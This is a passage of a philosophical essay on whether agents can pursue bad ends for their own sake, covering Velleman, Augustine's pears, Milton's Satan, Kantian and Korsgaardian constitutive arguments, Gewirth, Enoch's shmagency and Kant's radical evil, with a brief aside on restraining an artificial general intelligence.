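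Stocker's examples of rage and jealousy are a greater threat to the thesis. Someone who feels humiliated may want to hurt another person, not always the one who humiliated him, and may want to do it because it will hurt. Hume had noticed the same desire in himself. Defenders can answer that the angry man does see something good in the harm, since it would even the score or stop him feeling helpless. If he sincerely denies this, some of them distinguish how something appears to a person from what he believes about it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other to people who know they are equal. Revenge might likewise still look good to a man who believes it is worthless. But if the only evidence that it looks good to him is that he wants it, the thesis places no limit on what people can want.

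In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) tried to show where the thesis goes wrong. He began with an example from Donald Davidson, in which a man adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Davidson thought the natural way to express this desire was as a value judgement, such as "it is desirable to improve the taste", from which the man could reason to adding the sage. Velleman objected that small children want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting, and that adults teach them that idea by disciplining the desires they already have.

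A more careful defender may say that no such idea is necessary, because wanting a thing is already a way of regarding it as good, just as believing something is a way of regarding it as true. Velleman's answer turns on a comparison with daydreams:

1. Someone who daydreams that he is rich also regards it as true, but only in imagination, and his daydream is not a judgement about his finances.
2. A belief is a judgement because it aims at the truth, which means that people form it and give it up in ways designed to track what is true.
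3. A desire would therefore be a judgement of value only if it aimed in the same way at what is really good.
4. Desire aims at what is attainable. People can wish for the impossible, but they can only desire what seems possible and has not yet happened. Nothing similar suggests that it also aims at the good.

Defenders will dispute the last step. In Hume's example, a person who learns that a fruit isn't delicious stops wanting it, so the desire seems to depend on thinking the fruit good. Velleman can reply that many desires behave like this and that he needs only some that don't. Nobody can believe that he is five inches taller than he knows he is, because he would have to accept something he recognised as false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, it would be just as impossible to want something because it was bad, but Velleman thought that people in self-destructive moods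 do this all the time.

He imagines himself smashing crockery in complete despair after a terrible disappointment. He does it because it seems utterly worthless, and he would stop if it began to seem good for him, even as a release. Trying to feel better strikes him as one more ridiculous project.

Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, sets Kierkegaard and Anscombe against Velleman. In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard described a man who clings to his torment because he wants it to be evidence against the goodness of existence. For such a man, the point of refusing comfort is that he will not have let himself be fooled. The man who smashes crockery may be more like him than Velleman admits. Velleman writes that smashing things makes sense in light of despair, and that someone who acts for reasons must care about doing what makes sense. Gregory notes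 that this comes close to a rival thesis, the guise of reasons, which holds that people want to do only what they believe they have some reason to do. The man who smashes crockery could fit that thesis while hating everything good, and so could the diabolical arsonist, who takes the badness of the fire as his reason for lighting it.

Kieran Setiya also attacked the guise of reasons in "Sympathy for the Devil" (2010), which Wright sets out and answers. Setiya distinguished the reason *for which* somebody acts from a reason that *justifies* the act. He argued that to act intentionally, a person must have a belief about what he is doing and why, but need not believe that this reason counts in favour of doing it. In Setiya's example, a man has run out of a burning house in his underwear and left his family upstairs. When challenged, he agrees that the danger did not justify running away, but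 insists that it was why he ran.

The man in the example probably means that the danger to him did not justify leaving his family. He can think this and still see something good in staying alive, which is all the weak form requires. But Setiya's distinction does not depend on the example, and it seems possible to know why one is doing something without approving of it at all.

Wright replies that Setiya considers only people who are already acting, not people who are still deciding. If the man had stopped to deliberate, she argues, he would have treated the danger as relevant to whether he should run. She holds that a consideration is relevant to deliberation only if it counts for or against an option. But the guise of the good requires the agent to see something that counts for the act, and a relevant consideration may only count against it. A perverse man could treat an act's wickedness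 as highly relevant, agree that it counts against the act, and do the act for that reason. To rule him out, Wright would have to show that people cannot act on a consideration they regard only as an objection.

### Augustine's pears

Augustine, who wanted to combine Plato with Christianity, found an apparent counterexample in his own past. In the second book of the *Confessions*, he recalls a night in his sixteenth year when he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears were not tempting in colour or taste, and he had better ones at home. The boys tried a few and threw the rest to the pigs. Augustine knew that stealing was wrong, and the theft seems to have attracted him for that reason, since he writes that he loved the fault itself.

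But Augustine believed that every crime has an intelligible motive. A murderer, he says, wants his victim's wife or property, fears him, or wants revenge, and nobody would believe that he killed just for the sake of killing. So Augustine looked for a hidden good in the theft and found two candidates. One was a "maimed liberty", a feeble imitation of God's power that he could enjoy by breaking God's law and getting away with it. The other was the company of his friends. He repeatedly insists that he would not have stolen alone, and he remembers being ashamed that he was not as shameless as they were. Aquinas later used both candidates to defend the thesis, arguing that Augustine wanted to do what his friends did, or to break a rule, and that the theft was only a means.

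Schmid points out that the two motives fit badly together. A boy who wants to prove that he answers to nobody should not care so much what his friends think. Scott MacDonald has argued that the two motives moved Augustine only in combination. Gareth Matthews suggests that the friends weakened the boys' inhibitions but did not supply a motive. Schmid emphasises that the boys stole the pears together. Each wanted to take part in something exciting, and the plan may have emerged by accident as one boy jumped a fence and another found a ladder. Each boy then had a reason to join in, although none saw any point in what they were doing together.

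The case is consistent with the weak form, at least as a thesis about individuals, since each boy saw something good in taking part. It fits the strong form badly, because Augustine says that he knew the theft was wrong and gives no sign that he thought it the best thing to do. But his testimony is poor evidence even for the weak form. He looked for a hidden good because he already assumed there had to be one, and he doesn't seem to have been satisfied with what he found, since he is still asking at the end of the book who can untangle the knot.

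### Milton's Satan

In *Paradise Lost*, after his defeat in heaven, Satan says, "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe denied that this was senseless. We can ask Satan what is good about evil's being bad, and he might answer that good is impotent, slavish and inglorious. The good of choosing evil would then be his "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Liberty is a form of good, so we can understand his choice without asking anything further.

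Velleman called this "a rather sappy Satan". If Satan rejects the good only to gain liberty and glory, then those are his final goals and evil is merely his means to them. Velleman thought that the real Satan wants what he *rightly* considers unworthy of approval. This objection can be partly answered. Satan's liberty consists in defying God, so he can want the defiance for its own sake and not merely as a means to liberty. But he still wants it because it is free, whereas Velleman's Satan would want it because it is bad.

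Milton's text supports Anscombe. Satan immediately explains that through evil he will share the rule of the universe with God, so he sees an advantage in it and fits the weak form. It is harder to tell whether he fits the strong form. He has just said that all good is lost to him, so he may think evil is the best course left. But Korsgaard's version would require him to pretend that God deserved his rebellion, and he does not.

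This leaves open whether Velleman's purer Satan could exist. Joseph Raz, who defends the guise of the good, accepts that such a figure is intelligible but denies that he acts for reasons. Raz thinks he has deliberately turned his values upside down and is responding to the non-rational allure of being contrary. David Sussman argues that perverse agents damage their own capacity to act, because that capacity depends on exchanging justifications with other people, which they refuse to do. Setiya has asked whether a community of perverse agents might get along perfectly well. Holmen (2015), in *Action and the problem of evil*, concludes that nothing in human agency rules out diabolical evil. Kant denied that human beings have a diabolical will, for reasons examined in the section "Whether anyone can will evil because it is evil".

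### Terrible ends that seem good to someone

Even if the weak form is true, it excludes only ends that the agent sees as bad in every respect. Of the four arsonists, it could rule out only the diabolical one, and it allows even him if he finds the fire liberating. The zealot thinks the fire is good, and the spectacle-seeker admires the flames. Caligula can regard other people's suffering as the finest thing in the world. The thesis does not count against any of these goals, because it concerns only how an end looks to the person who has it, and a monstrous end can look splendid to that person.

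The strong form of the thesis would exclude more. If people always pursued what they judged best overall, anyone who did wrong would either believe it was right or think something else mattered more. On Korsgaard's version, the only possibility left is that they mistakenly believe it was right. But the smoker and the pear thief are much more familiar to most of us than any theory on which they cannot exist, so the strong form is harder to believe, even though it would matter most for bad goals.

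### Agents with no idea of the good

Animals and babies want things and pursue them, although they have no concept of value. Defenders of the thesis have dealt with this in different ways. Raz applies it to intentions but not to desires. Jennifer Hawkins argues that babies have an impression, more basic than a belief about value, that a response such as grabbing an object makes sense. Sergio Tenenbaum denies that anyone who wants something must represent it as good. Someone can believe that it is raining without also believing that it is true that it is raining, and in the same way a creature could want something without thinking about goodness.

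If seeing something as good requires a belief about value, the thesis does not apply to agents without such beliefs, so it cannot restrict their goals. If seeing something as good requires only that an agent's wants guide its behaviour in an organised way, the thesis may well apply to these agents, but it excludes none of their goals, because an agent can pursue any goal in an organised way.

*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* considers a possible middle position, on which an agent responds to a consideration *as* a reason without representing it as one. It finds the idea promising, but only on a reductive account of reasons, which explains what reasons are in other terms. Even then, the agent need not respond to good reasons rather than bad ones. A defender of the guise of the good may say that the amoral arsonist is not acting for reasons in the full sense, but the arsonist may still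 plan the fire carefully and carry it out.

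## Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

To show that the amoral arsonist or Gibbard's Caligula reasons badly, one has to start from something that neither man can reject. Kantian philosophers start from the fact that both men act. They argue that anyone who acts, for whatever purpose, is thereby committed to certain norms, including moral ones. Philosophers call this a constitutive argument because it appeals to what makes something an action or someone an agent. If such an argument succeeded, it would apply to the destroyer of towns as much as to the benefactor.

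### Maxims, imperatives and the will

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant used the word "maxim" for the principle on which a person acts. One of his examples is a man in need of money whose maxim is to borrow it and promise to repay, although he knows he never will. A law, by contrast, is a principle on which every rational being ought to act. People adopt maxims based on their own inclinations, and often in ignorance, so a maxim may be foolish or wicked.

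Human beings have inclinations that pull against reason, so for them its principles are imperatives. Beings who always did what reason required would have no use for the word "ought". A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because he has a certain purpose. Kant remarked that a physician's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing a victim are of equal worth as rules of skill, since both achieve their purpose perfectly, whether or not that purpose is good. He complained that parents, who don't know what aims their children will have in later life, teach them skills useful for almost any aim but usually neglect to teach them which aims are worth having.

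Some hypothetical imperatives concern happiness, which Kant thought every human being wants by nature. We cannot work out exact instructions for happiness by reason, because nobody knows precisely what would make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be miserable. We can learn only general advice from experience, such as to eat sensibly and be polite.

A person can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the purpose. Someone who no longer wants to kill his rival can ignore the poisoner's rules. But a categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want. Kant thought that there was only one, and that he could work out its content from this feature alone. Because it applies regardless of purpose, its content cannot come from a purpose, so it can require only that a person's maxim be fit to serve as a law for everybody. Kant stated it roughly as follows: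 act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. The borrower's maxim fails this test because if everyone who needed money made false promises, nobody would believe the promises or lend, and the borrower would get nothing.

In later works, Kant distinguished two sides of the will. The lawgiving will (*Wille*) is practical reason as the source of the moral law. The power of choice (*Willkür*) is the capacity to adopt maxims, whether or not they agree with the law. Formosa, in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil*, describes the lawgiving will as legislating norms and the power of choice as making executive decisions in light of them. The dishonest borrower chooses to make the false promise even though his own reason forbids it.

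### From freedom to the moral law

Kant's central argument comes in *The concept of freedom is the key to the explanation*, the short passage that opens the third part of the *Groundwork*. It can be set out in seven steps:

1. A will is a kind of cause. It is the power by which living beings, in so far as they are rational, bring things about.
2. Causes work according to laws. To call a spark the cause of a fire is to imply that, given the spark, the fire had to follow.
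3. A free will is therefore not lawless. If it followed no law, it would not be a cause, and so it would not be a will.
4. A free will can act without any outside cause determining it. In nature, something else always sets each cause to work, so a free will cannot take its law from nature.
5. The only remaining possibility is that it gives itself a law. Kant called this autonomy.
6. A will that is a law to itself acts only on maxims that could also serve as universal laws.
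7. This is exactly what the categorical imperative requires. A free will and a will under moral laws are therefore the same thing.

Kant counted a person's own inclinations among the outside causes, because people find inclinations in themselves and do not choose them.

Henry Allison, an American scholar of Kant, named the conclusion the reciprocity thesis because it means that freedom and the moral law imply each other. Tenenbaum writes in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III* that commentators all agree Kant held some version of the thesis throughout his mature work, but disagree about how his arguments are meant to derive the law from freedom or freedom from the law.

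The thesis seems to imply that wrongdoers are not free. Henry Sidgwick objected in 1888 that if only a will that follows the moral law is free, nobody freely commits a crime, so nobody is to blame for one. Kant's distinction between two sides of the will, the lawgiving will and the power of choice, helps answer this objection. A will can be *under* a law without obeying it. The criminal's lawgiving will binds him to the moral law, but his power of choice remains free to depart from it.

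The thesis also applies only to free agents, and Kant did not claim to prove that anyone is free. He argued that rational beings have to act on the assumption that they are. Suppose a man learns that a hypnotist planted his opinion that a bridge is safe. He can no longer treat the opinion as his own judgement, because he now attributes it to the hypnotist. Similarly, Kant thought, nobody can reason about what to do while attributing the conclusion to an alien impulse. Any law that would bind a free being therefore binds, in practice, anyone who reasons about what to do, even if nobody can prove that they are free.

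### From some law to this law

The argument uses "law" in two senses. A causal law describes what always happens, but people can break the moral law, as a liar does every time he lies. If free wills followed the moral law as stones follow the law of gravity, no one would do wrong. Kant's defenders can retreat to the weaker and plausible claim that a choice must rest on some principle if it is to differ from a twitch. But then the first five steps establish only that a free agent acts on a principle of its own, and the conclusion depends on the sixth.

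The destroyer of towns can adopt his principle in a general form and will that everyone ruin every town they can. If everyone did, he would get what he wants sooner, whereas the dishonest borrower would no longer get his loan if everyone borrowed dishonestly. Under another of Kant's tests, a person must be able to consistently *will* a world in which everyone acts on his maxim. Most destroyers would fail this test, since they would not want their own houses knocked down. But a destroyer who was content to lose his own house would have no conflict in his will, unless every rational being necessarily wills its own safety or the help of others, which would need a separate argument.

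Allison tried to repair the step, and Reath (1993) summarises his version in *Intelligible character and the reciprocity thesis*. Rational agents have to be able to justify what they do. If they are also free in Kant's full sense, they have to be able to justify even their most basic maxims. A man can't justify a basic maxim by pointing to his nature, for instance by saying that he has always liked fires, because a free agent can ask whether to act on that liking. Once he has set aside every fact of this kind, he is left with considerations that don't depend on who he is.

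This improves on Kant's own wording, because it explains why a free agent cannot simply follow its desires. But it still seems to fall short of morality. The principle that every person ought to pursue his own interests and ignore everyone else's favours nobody in particular, and anybody could offer it as a justification, yet it requires no respect for other people. The same is true of an impartial principle of universal ruin. Kant's morality requires considerations that take everyone into account, and a consideration can hold for everyone without doing that. A person might also just adopt his most basic maxim, with nothing to justify it. Allison would regard such a choice as less than rational, but it is not obviously impossible.

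Formosa admits that it is far from clear at first why an agent who stopped treating moral reasons as authoritative should lose the ability to deliberate. He answers that, for Kant, the same faculty of reason produces both kinds of imperative. A being that could not even formulate categorical imperatives could not formulate hypothetical ones either, and so could not weigh its desires by any standard. (Kant relied on a similar thought when he denied that an evil reason is possible, which the section "Whether anyone can will evil because it is evil" examines.) But someone may grasp a rule that holds for everyone with a certain aim and never accept one that holds for people whatever their aims. The poisoner relies on a rule of the first kind when he assumes that anyone who wanted this victim dead would need a dose of a certain size.

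Even if Formosa is right about what a reasoner must be able to formulate, the reasoner may not care about it. Formosa describes a rational amoralist who sees which maxims would suit everybody but is not much moved by them, and asks what he would gain. Kant allows for this figure in the *Religion*, where he writes that even if a being has reason and recognises that some maxims are fit to be universal laws, it does not follow that reason can determine its choices unconditionally. If so, Kant cannot conclude that morality moves a being merely from the fact that it reasons.

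Kant raised a further difficulty in the *Groundwork* when he asked why anyone should submit to the principle of acting only on universal laws. He conceded that he did not yet have a satisfactory answer. He suspected a circle in which people suppose that they are free because they think of themselves as under moral laws, and then infer that they are under moral laws because they have supposed that they are free.

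Kant hoped to escape the circle by distinguishing two standpoints. When a person regards his actions as events, he places himself in the world of the senses, where his desires explain what he does. When he reasons, he places himself in a "world of understanding", where he is the author of his own principles. Kant claimed that the world of understanding is the ground of the world of the senses, and that its law therefore has authority over a person's desires. This inference is hard to accept. Even if something more fundamental than his desires explains a person's conduct, that alone gives him no reason to obey it.

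Kant thought that ordinary experience confirmed his conclusion. He wrote that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when somebody shows him examples of honesty, steadfastness and sympathy. His inclinations prevent him from becoming one, and he wishes to be rid of them too. This is probably true of many scoundrels. But it is a prediction about people, and if somebody like Caligula felt no such wish, the prediction would be false, and Caligula would not have made an error by not feeling it.

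### The fact of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant kept the reciprocity thesis but stopped trying to derive the moral law from freedom. He now held that people are directly aware of the moral law whenever they consider what to do, and that they learn from it that they are free. He called this awareness a "fact of reason" because nobody can derive it from anything more basic.

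Kant's best illustration is a man who claims he cannot resist his lust. If a gallows stood outside the house where he meant to satisfy it, and he knew he would be hanged immediately afterwards, he would find that he could resist. Now suppose his prince threatens him with the same gallows unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He may not dare to say he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he could. According to Kant, he judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so discovers a freedom he would not otherwise have known he had.

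If Kant is right about this man, reason by itself can oppose the strongest desire there is. Hume's claim that only a passion can hold back a passion would then be false, and Korsgaard's reply to Williams would succeed. Hume's followers would say the man has mistaken a calm feeling, such as pity or shame, for reason. The example cannot show whether Kant or Hume is right, because the man would give the same answer either way.

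The new argument has a more limited audience. In the *Groundwork*, Kant hoped to argue to morality from freedom, which even a sceptic must assume he has. In the second *Critique* he began with moral awareness, so a person who sincerely reports having none has no argument to answer. Kant would have replied that there are no such people, and that anyone who claims to be one is deceiving himself or us. Scholars disagree about whether Kant had decided that the earlier argument failed. Either way, we cannot use the fact of reason to argue with Caligula from premises he accepts.

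### Korsgaard on acting badly

Korsgaard has tried to avoid relying on either the two worlds or the fact of reason. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she began with objects that have a purpose. A house is for sheltering people, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad one, even if its builder never cared about keeping out the rain. The standard applies to him because he is building a house. Korsgaard held that action also has a purpose, which is to make a person the author of what he does. In her view, someone who merely gives way to his strongest impulse has not really acted, because the impulse produced the movement without him. For the act to be his own, he must have governed himself as a whole.

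From this she argued that people must act on universal principles. Suppose that a man could decide to act on a desire on one occasion, with no implications for any other. Then nothing would distinguish him from the desire. He would be just a series of impulses, and no one would be deciding. To be an agent, he must therefore treat his reason as one that would hold again in similar circumstances, at least until he finds cause to revise it.

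Korsgaard borrowed the rest of her account from Plato, who compared the soul to a city. A city can act only if it has a constitution that settles who decides, and a badly constituted city acts badly because its decisions do not represent the whole city. Korsgaard concluded that a bad person's acts are defective in the same sense. They fail at what actions are for, as a leaking roof fails at what roofs are for. She thought that only the moral law could unify a person completely.

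Many wicked people seem to be well unified. G. A. Cohen, replying to an earlier book of Korsgaard's, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code demands something hideous, he may be tempted to shirk, but he overcomes the temptation and does it. He resists impulses and keeps to his principles even at great personal sacrifice, which looks like exactly the self-government Korsgaard admires. A decent man who is torn between duty and comfort, and gives in to comfort about half the time, is much less unified.

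Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's code does in a sense bind him, but argued that he would abandon it if he reflected further. He values his ends because he has chosen them, so he must value himself as a being that chooses. Since other people are also beings that choose, he must value them too. This last step is difficult to defend because he may value his own power of choice because it is his, just as a father can value his own child without being committed to valuing every child equally. Korsgaard answered that reasons are public by nature, so nobody can have a reason that is a reason only for him. She compared dealing with other people to dealing with one's own future self, who must also be able to share one's reasons if plans are to last. But the Mafioso's future self, unlike his victims, will normally have inherited his projects, memories and code.

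Korsgaard's view also faces a dilemma about unity. If we can measure how unified someone is without asking whether he is moral, then whether wicked people are less unified is an empirical question, and the Mafioso suggests that some are not. If only a moral person counts as fully unified, the Mafioso does fall short, but then we have used morality to judge his unity and cannot use his lack of unity to explain what is wrong with being immoral. Her argument against acting on a single impulse is better, because it explains what is wrong with people who cannot stick to anything, but Caligula can stick to his goals, so it does not apply to him.

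### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, set out in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to derive rights from agency without assuming anything moral at the start. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, outline the argument. Each agent is supposed to go through it in the first person:

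1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have claimed this right only on the ground that I am an agent, so every agent has the same right.

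If the argument works, anyone who claims the right for himself and denies it to other agents contradicts himself. The second step is a form of the guise of the good, and Velleman's despairing agent, who smashes crockery, would not accept it. Most of the controversy concerns the fifth step.

Bernard Williams thought an agent could admit he needs his freedom and still not claim a right to it. He may want other people to leave him alone, and do his best to make them, without thinking that they have any reason to. A goalkeeper needs the striker to miss but does not think the striker *ought* to. Caligula could regard everyone else in the same way, as opponents who will naturally try to stop him.

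Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. To handle the move from "I" to "every agent", they used David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now". In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whoever utters it and in whatever circumstances, as "I am here now" seems to be. Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises under this notion of validity. Another program, Nitpick, found a possible situation, containing only one individual, in which all the axioms are true together, so the theory does not contradict itself.

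To get a valid proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that anything necessarily good from an agent's perspective ought to come about if it is possible. Another amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", so that whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible. A further premise defines interference, so that somebody interferes with a person's freedom and well-being exactly when that person cannot enjoy them.

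The fifth step depends heavily on the added premise about goodness. This premise goes from what is good for one agent to an "ought" that is not attached to anyone, which can later become an obligation on everybody else. Williams refused to make this move. Because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller entered the premise as an axiom, their proof shows only what follows if one accepts it. The premise about interference is also odd. Read literally, it implies that if a landslide traps a lone walker, so that he can no longer enjoy his freedom and well-being, some individual must be interfering with him.

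Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked Gewirth's argument by computer, with every premise stated explicitly. A critic who rejects the conclusion must now say which premise he rejects, and can no longer complain in general terms that Gewirth relied on a hidden assumption. The check cannot establish that the premises are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not set out to defend Gewirth's theory. Caligula would agree that he needs his freedom but deny that anything follows about what other people ought to do.

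### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch raised a different objection to Korsgaard and Velleman in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He granted for the sake of argument that they had correctly identified an aim every agent must have, and asked why anyone should care about being an agent. If Korsgaard tells a man that he does not count as an agent unless he aims to constitute himself, the man may answer that he is happy to be a *shmagent*, someone who does things very much like actions but lacks that aim. He fails by standards of agency that he never accepted.

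Enoch compared agency to chess. Someone who moves the pieces to make pretty patterns, and has no interest in checkmate, is perhaps not playing chess. But that gives him no reason to go for checkmate unless he already has a reason to play chess. Enoch argued that the aims that define agency likewise give a person reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that the constitutive argument cannot supply that reason.

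Luca Ferrero, among others, replied in 2009 that agency differs from chess in this respect. A person can consider whether to take up chess without already playing it, but anyone who considers whether to be an agent, and decides on the basis of the answer, is already acting as one. Someone can end his agency by killing himself, but if he does so deliberately, he does it as an agent. The shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is therefore asking as an agent, and the standards of agency already apply to him.

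Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that people can be unable to avoid an activity without having any reason to do it well. If kidnappers forced a man to play chess all his life, he could still wonder whether he had any reason to win. Enoch also denied that the objection has to come from a shmagent, because its merit does not depend on who raises it. An agent can ask whether the aims of agency give anyone reasons, just as a person who cannot help trusting his eyes can ask whether they are reliable.

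Defenders of the constitutive argument can fairly object that the kidnapped man is a poor comparison. He can move the pieces without aiming at checkmate, whereas an agent is supposed to have the aims of agency whether he likes it or not, and so never faces the question of whether to adopt them. This seems right for the most basic aims. A man who never took any means to his ends could hardly have ends, so it is not clear that he could deliberate about giving up means and ends altogether.

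But the reply works only for the kind of agency that nobody can do without. Caligula has ends, takes the means to them, sticks to his plans and thinks about what to do next. If agency requires only this, he cannot escape its standards, but he already meets them. If it also requires respect for other people, he does not meet its standards, and he shows that someone can deliberate and act effectively without being an agent in this richer sense. He is then a shmagent, and he can ask Enoch's question. The more morality philosophers build into agency, the easier agency is to do without. Korsgaard and Gewirth would say that respect for others follows from the thinner kind of agency without being built in. But their claim depends on moving from one's own choices to everyone's, and Caligula has been given no good reason to take the steps involved.

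### Irrational but still possible

If one of these arguments were repaired and turned out to be sound, it would follow that Caligula is irrational in pursuing his highest aim, but not that he could not pursue it. Kant used the word "ought" specifically for beings who may fail to do what their reason requires. For Korsgaard, a defective action is still an action, just as a house that leaks is still a house. Gewirth's wrongdoer contradicts himself, but people often do that without coming to any harm. A sound argument would therefore matter a great deal for judging Caligula, but hardly at all for working out whether he is dangerous.

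Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report a proposal that has the same limit. In 2014, András Kornai suggested that Gewirth's principle could restrain an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, because the machine could not violate human rights without contradicting itself. Even if the argument were sound, it would restrain the machine only if its designers had also made sure it acted on what it could prove.

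Kant faced the human version of this gap. If the moral law comes from a person's own reason, ignorance cannot explain his decision to break it, and Kant did not think that his desires could determine that decision. In his account of radical evil, eight years after the *Groundwork*, Kant tried to explain how someone could freely choose a maxim that his own reason condemns.

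## Kant's account of radical evil

Kant began *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) with two old opinions about human beings. Poets and priests have always complained that the world lies in evil and is getting worse. A smaller party, which Kant traced from Seneca to Rousseau, believes the world is getting better, or at least that people have a natural tendency to improve (6:19-20, citing the Academy edition by volume and page). Kant suspected both parties had misread experience. We call a man evil because his acts let us infer that his maxims are evil, but we cannot observe his maxims, and sometimes he cannot either (6:20).

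Kant therefore asked what an evil maxim would have to be like, given that the person who adopts it is free and knows the moral law. His answer implies that someone can be evil without having any bad final goals.

### How an incentive moves a free will

Kant held that an incentive can determine a free will to act only if the person has taken it into his maxim, meaning he has made it a general rule for his conduct (6:23-24). Henry Allison named this the incorporation thesis. Suppose a shopkeeper could overcharge a customer, and he wants the money. On Hume's account, he will overcharge her if this desire is stronger than whatever opposes it. Kant's view is that the desire may tempt him, but he acts on it only by adopting some principle, such as overcharging whenever he needs money and nobody will notice. He need not put the principle into words.

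If Kant was right that an incentive can move a person to act only if he takes it into his maxim, no wrongdoer can truthfully say that his desires made him do it. Kant also used this thesis to argue that nobody is morally neutral. If the moral law had no power to move human beings, a will that failed to follow it would merely lack an incentive to do so, and would be neutral in the way that indifference is neutral between pleasure and pain. But the law does move them, so when a person's will does not agree with it, some contrary incentive must be at work, and he must have taken that incentive into his maxim himself (6:22-24).

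Kant concluded that a person's character, at its deepest level, is either good or evil. He thought no one could be good in some ways and evil in others, because the moral law is a single law that covers everything a person does (6:24-25). On this view, when a man who is cruel at home is honest in his shop, he is following a rule about trade that happens to agree with the moral law, not obeying the moral law itself.

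### Three predispositions to good

Before explaining evil, Kant described three predispositions in human nature that he considered good (6:26-28). A predisposition, in his sense, is part of what makes a being the kind of being it is. The predisposition to *animality* consists of drives to stay alive, to have and care for children, and to live with others, none of which require reasoning. The predisposition to *humanity* requires reasoning because it leads people to judge their happiness by comparing themselves with others. At first they only want to be equal, so that nobody can look down on them. The predisposition to *personality* is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive by itself.

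People can misuse the first two predispositions, animality and humanity. Kant wrote that vices can be grafted onto them, such as gluttony and drunkenness onto animality. The vices grafted onto humanity are worse. Fear that others will gain the upper hand turns the wish for equality into a wish for superiority, and then into jealousy and rivalry. At their extreme, these become envy, ingratitude and delight in other people's misfortunes, which Kant called "the diabolical vices" (6:27). Nothing evil can be grafted onto the third predisposition, personality.

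Merritt, in *Kant on Evil*, takes the gardening metaphor seriously. A graft draws on the energy of the rootstock and turns it to another end. People need to take an interest in their own powers to develop them, and the same interest can be twisted into pleasure in a rival's failure. In Merritt's reading, radical evil is the damage to the rootstock that allows it to accept such grafts.

Kant therefore allowed for final goals that are bad in the sense used in the first section. For example, a shopkeeper may want his competitor to go bankrupt even though he would gain nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing him ruined. Kant would trace this desire to an innocent wish not to be looked down on. He thought that even the diabolical vices do not involve willing evil because it is evil. The section "Whether anyone can will evil because it is evil" examines this distinction.

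Kant treated personality as a separate predisposition because he did not think the ability to reason guarantees a moral incentive. The section "What Kant's account implies for rational but misaligned artificial agents" covers the implications for a being that reasons without one.

### Frailty, impurity and wickedness

Kant distinguished three degrees of the human propensity to evil (6:29-30), which three shopkeepers can illustrate. A *frail* shopkeeper sincerely resolves to charge fair prices, but in a bad month he pads a bill and is ashamed of it. Kant illustrated frailty with St Paul's complaint that he does not do what he wants. An *impure* shopkeeper charges fair prices and respects his duty, but this respect would not keep him honest if he didn't also enjoy his good name. A *wicked* shopkeeper has adopted a maxim that puts other incentives before the moral law.

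Frailty is hard to reconcile with the incorporation thesis. If no desire can move a free person until he takes it into a maxim, then the desire for money did not overpower the frail shopkeeper. He must have adopted a maxim such as charging fair prices except when he is short of money, which makes him look much like the wicked shopkeeper. Formosa, in *Kant on the Radical Evil of Human Nature* (2007), treats the three degrees as forms of a single moral orientation. In his account, frail people often make an exception for themselves while still believing in the rule, and they deceive themselves about what they have done, which wicked people do not need to do. This preserves a difference between the two shopkeepers, but it makes weakness look more like dishonesty than it usually feels.

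Kant's standard for impurity is strict. He counted ambition and even sympathy among the incentives that agree with duty only by accident, because each could equally well lead a person to break the moral law (6:30-31). A shopkeeper who is honest because he is fond of his customers might cheat a supplier to keep their prices down. If every incentive belongs either to morality or to self-love, then Kant's "self-love" has to include kindness to other people, which people don't ordinarily call selfish.

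### The reversed order of incentives

Kant did not blame evil on the body. Desires are innocent, he thought, and people are not responsible for having them (6:34-35). Nor did he think that human reason could cast off the moral law and make opposition to it an incentive. He placed evil in how a person ranks two incentives that everybody has (6:36). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has the moral law as one incentive and self-love as another, and takes both into his maxim.
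2. Either incentive would be enough to move him if he had no other.
3. If a person's moral character depended only on which incentives he took into his maxim, everyone would be good and evil at once, which Kant has already ruled out.
4. The two incentives cannot have equal standing, so a person must make one of them the condition for following the other.
5. A good person pursues his own happiness on condition that he does his duty. An evil person does his duty on condition that it suits his self-love.

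Two shopkeepers work in the same street. One wants to make money as long as he can do it honestly, and the other is willing to be honest as long as it makes him money. Suppose that overcharging a regular customer would bring the second shopkeeper an extra £5, but there is a one in ten chance that she would notice and he would lose future trade worth £200. The expected loss is £20, so he charges her the correct price, as the first shopkeeper does. Then a stranger comes in who is leaving town that evening and will never return. The second shopkeeper has no future trade to lose, so he overcharges the stranger. If strangers hardly ever visit the town, the two men's accounts may match for thirty years.

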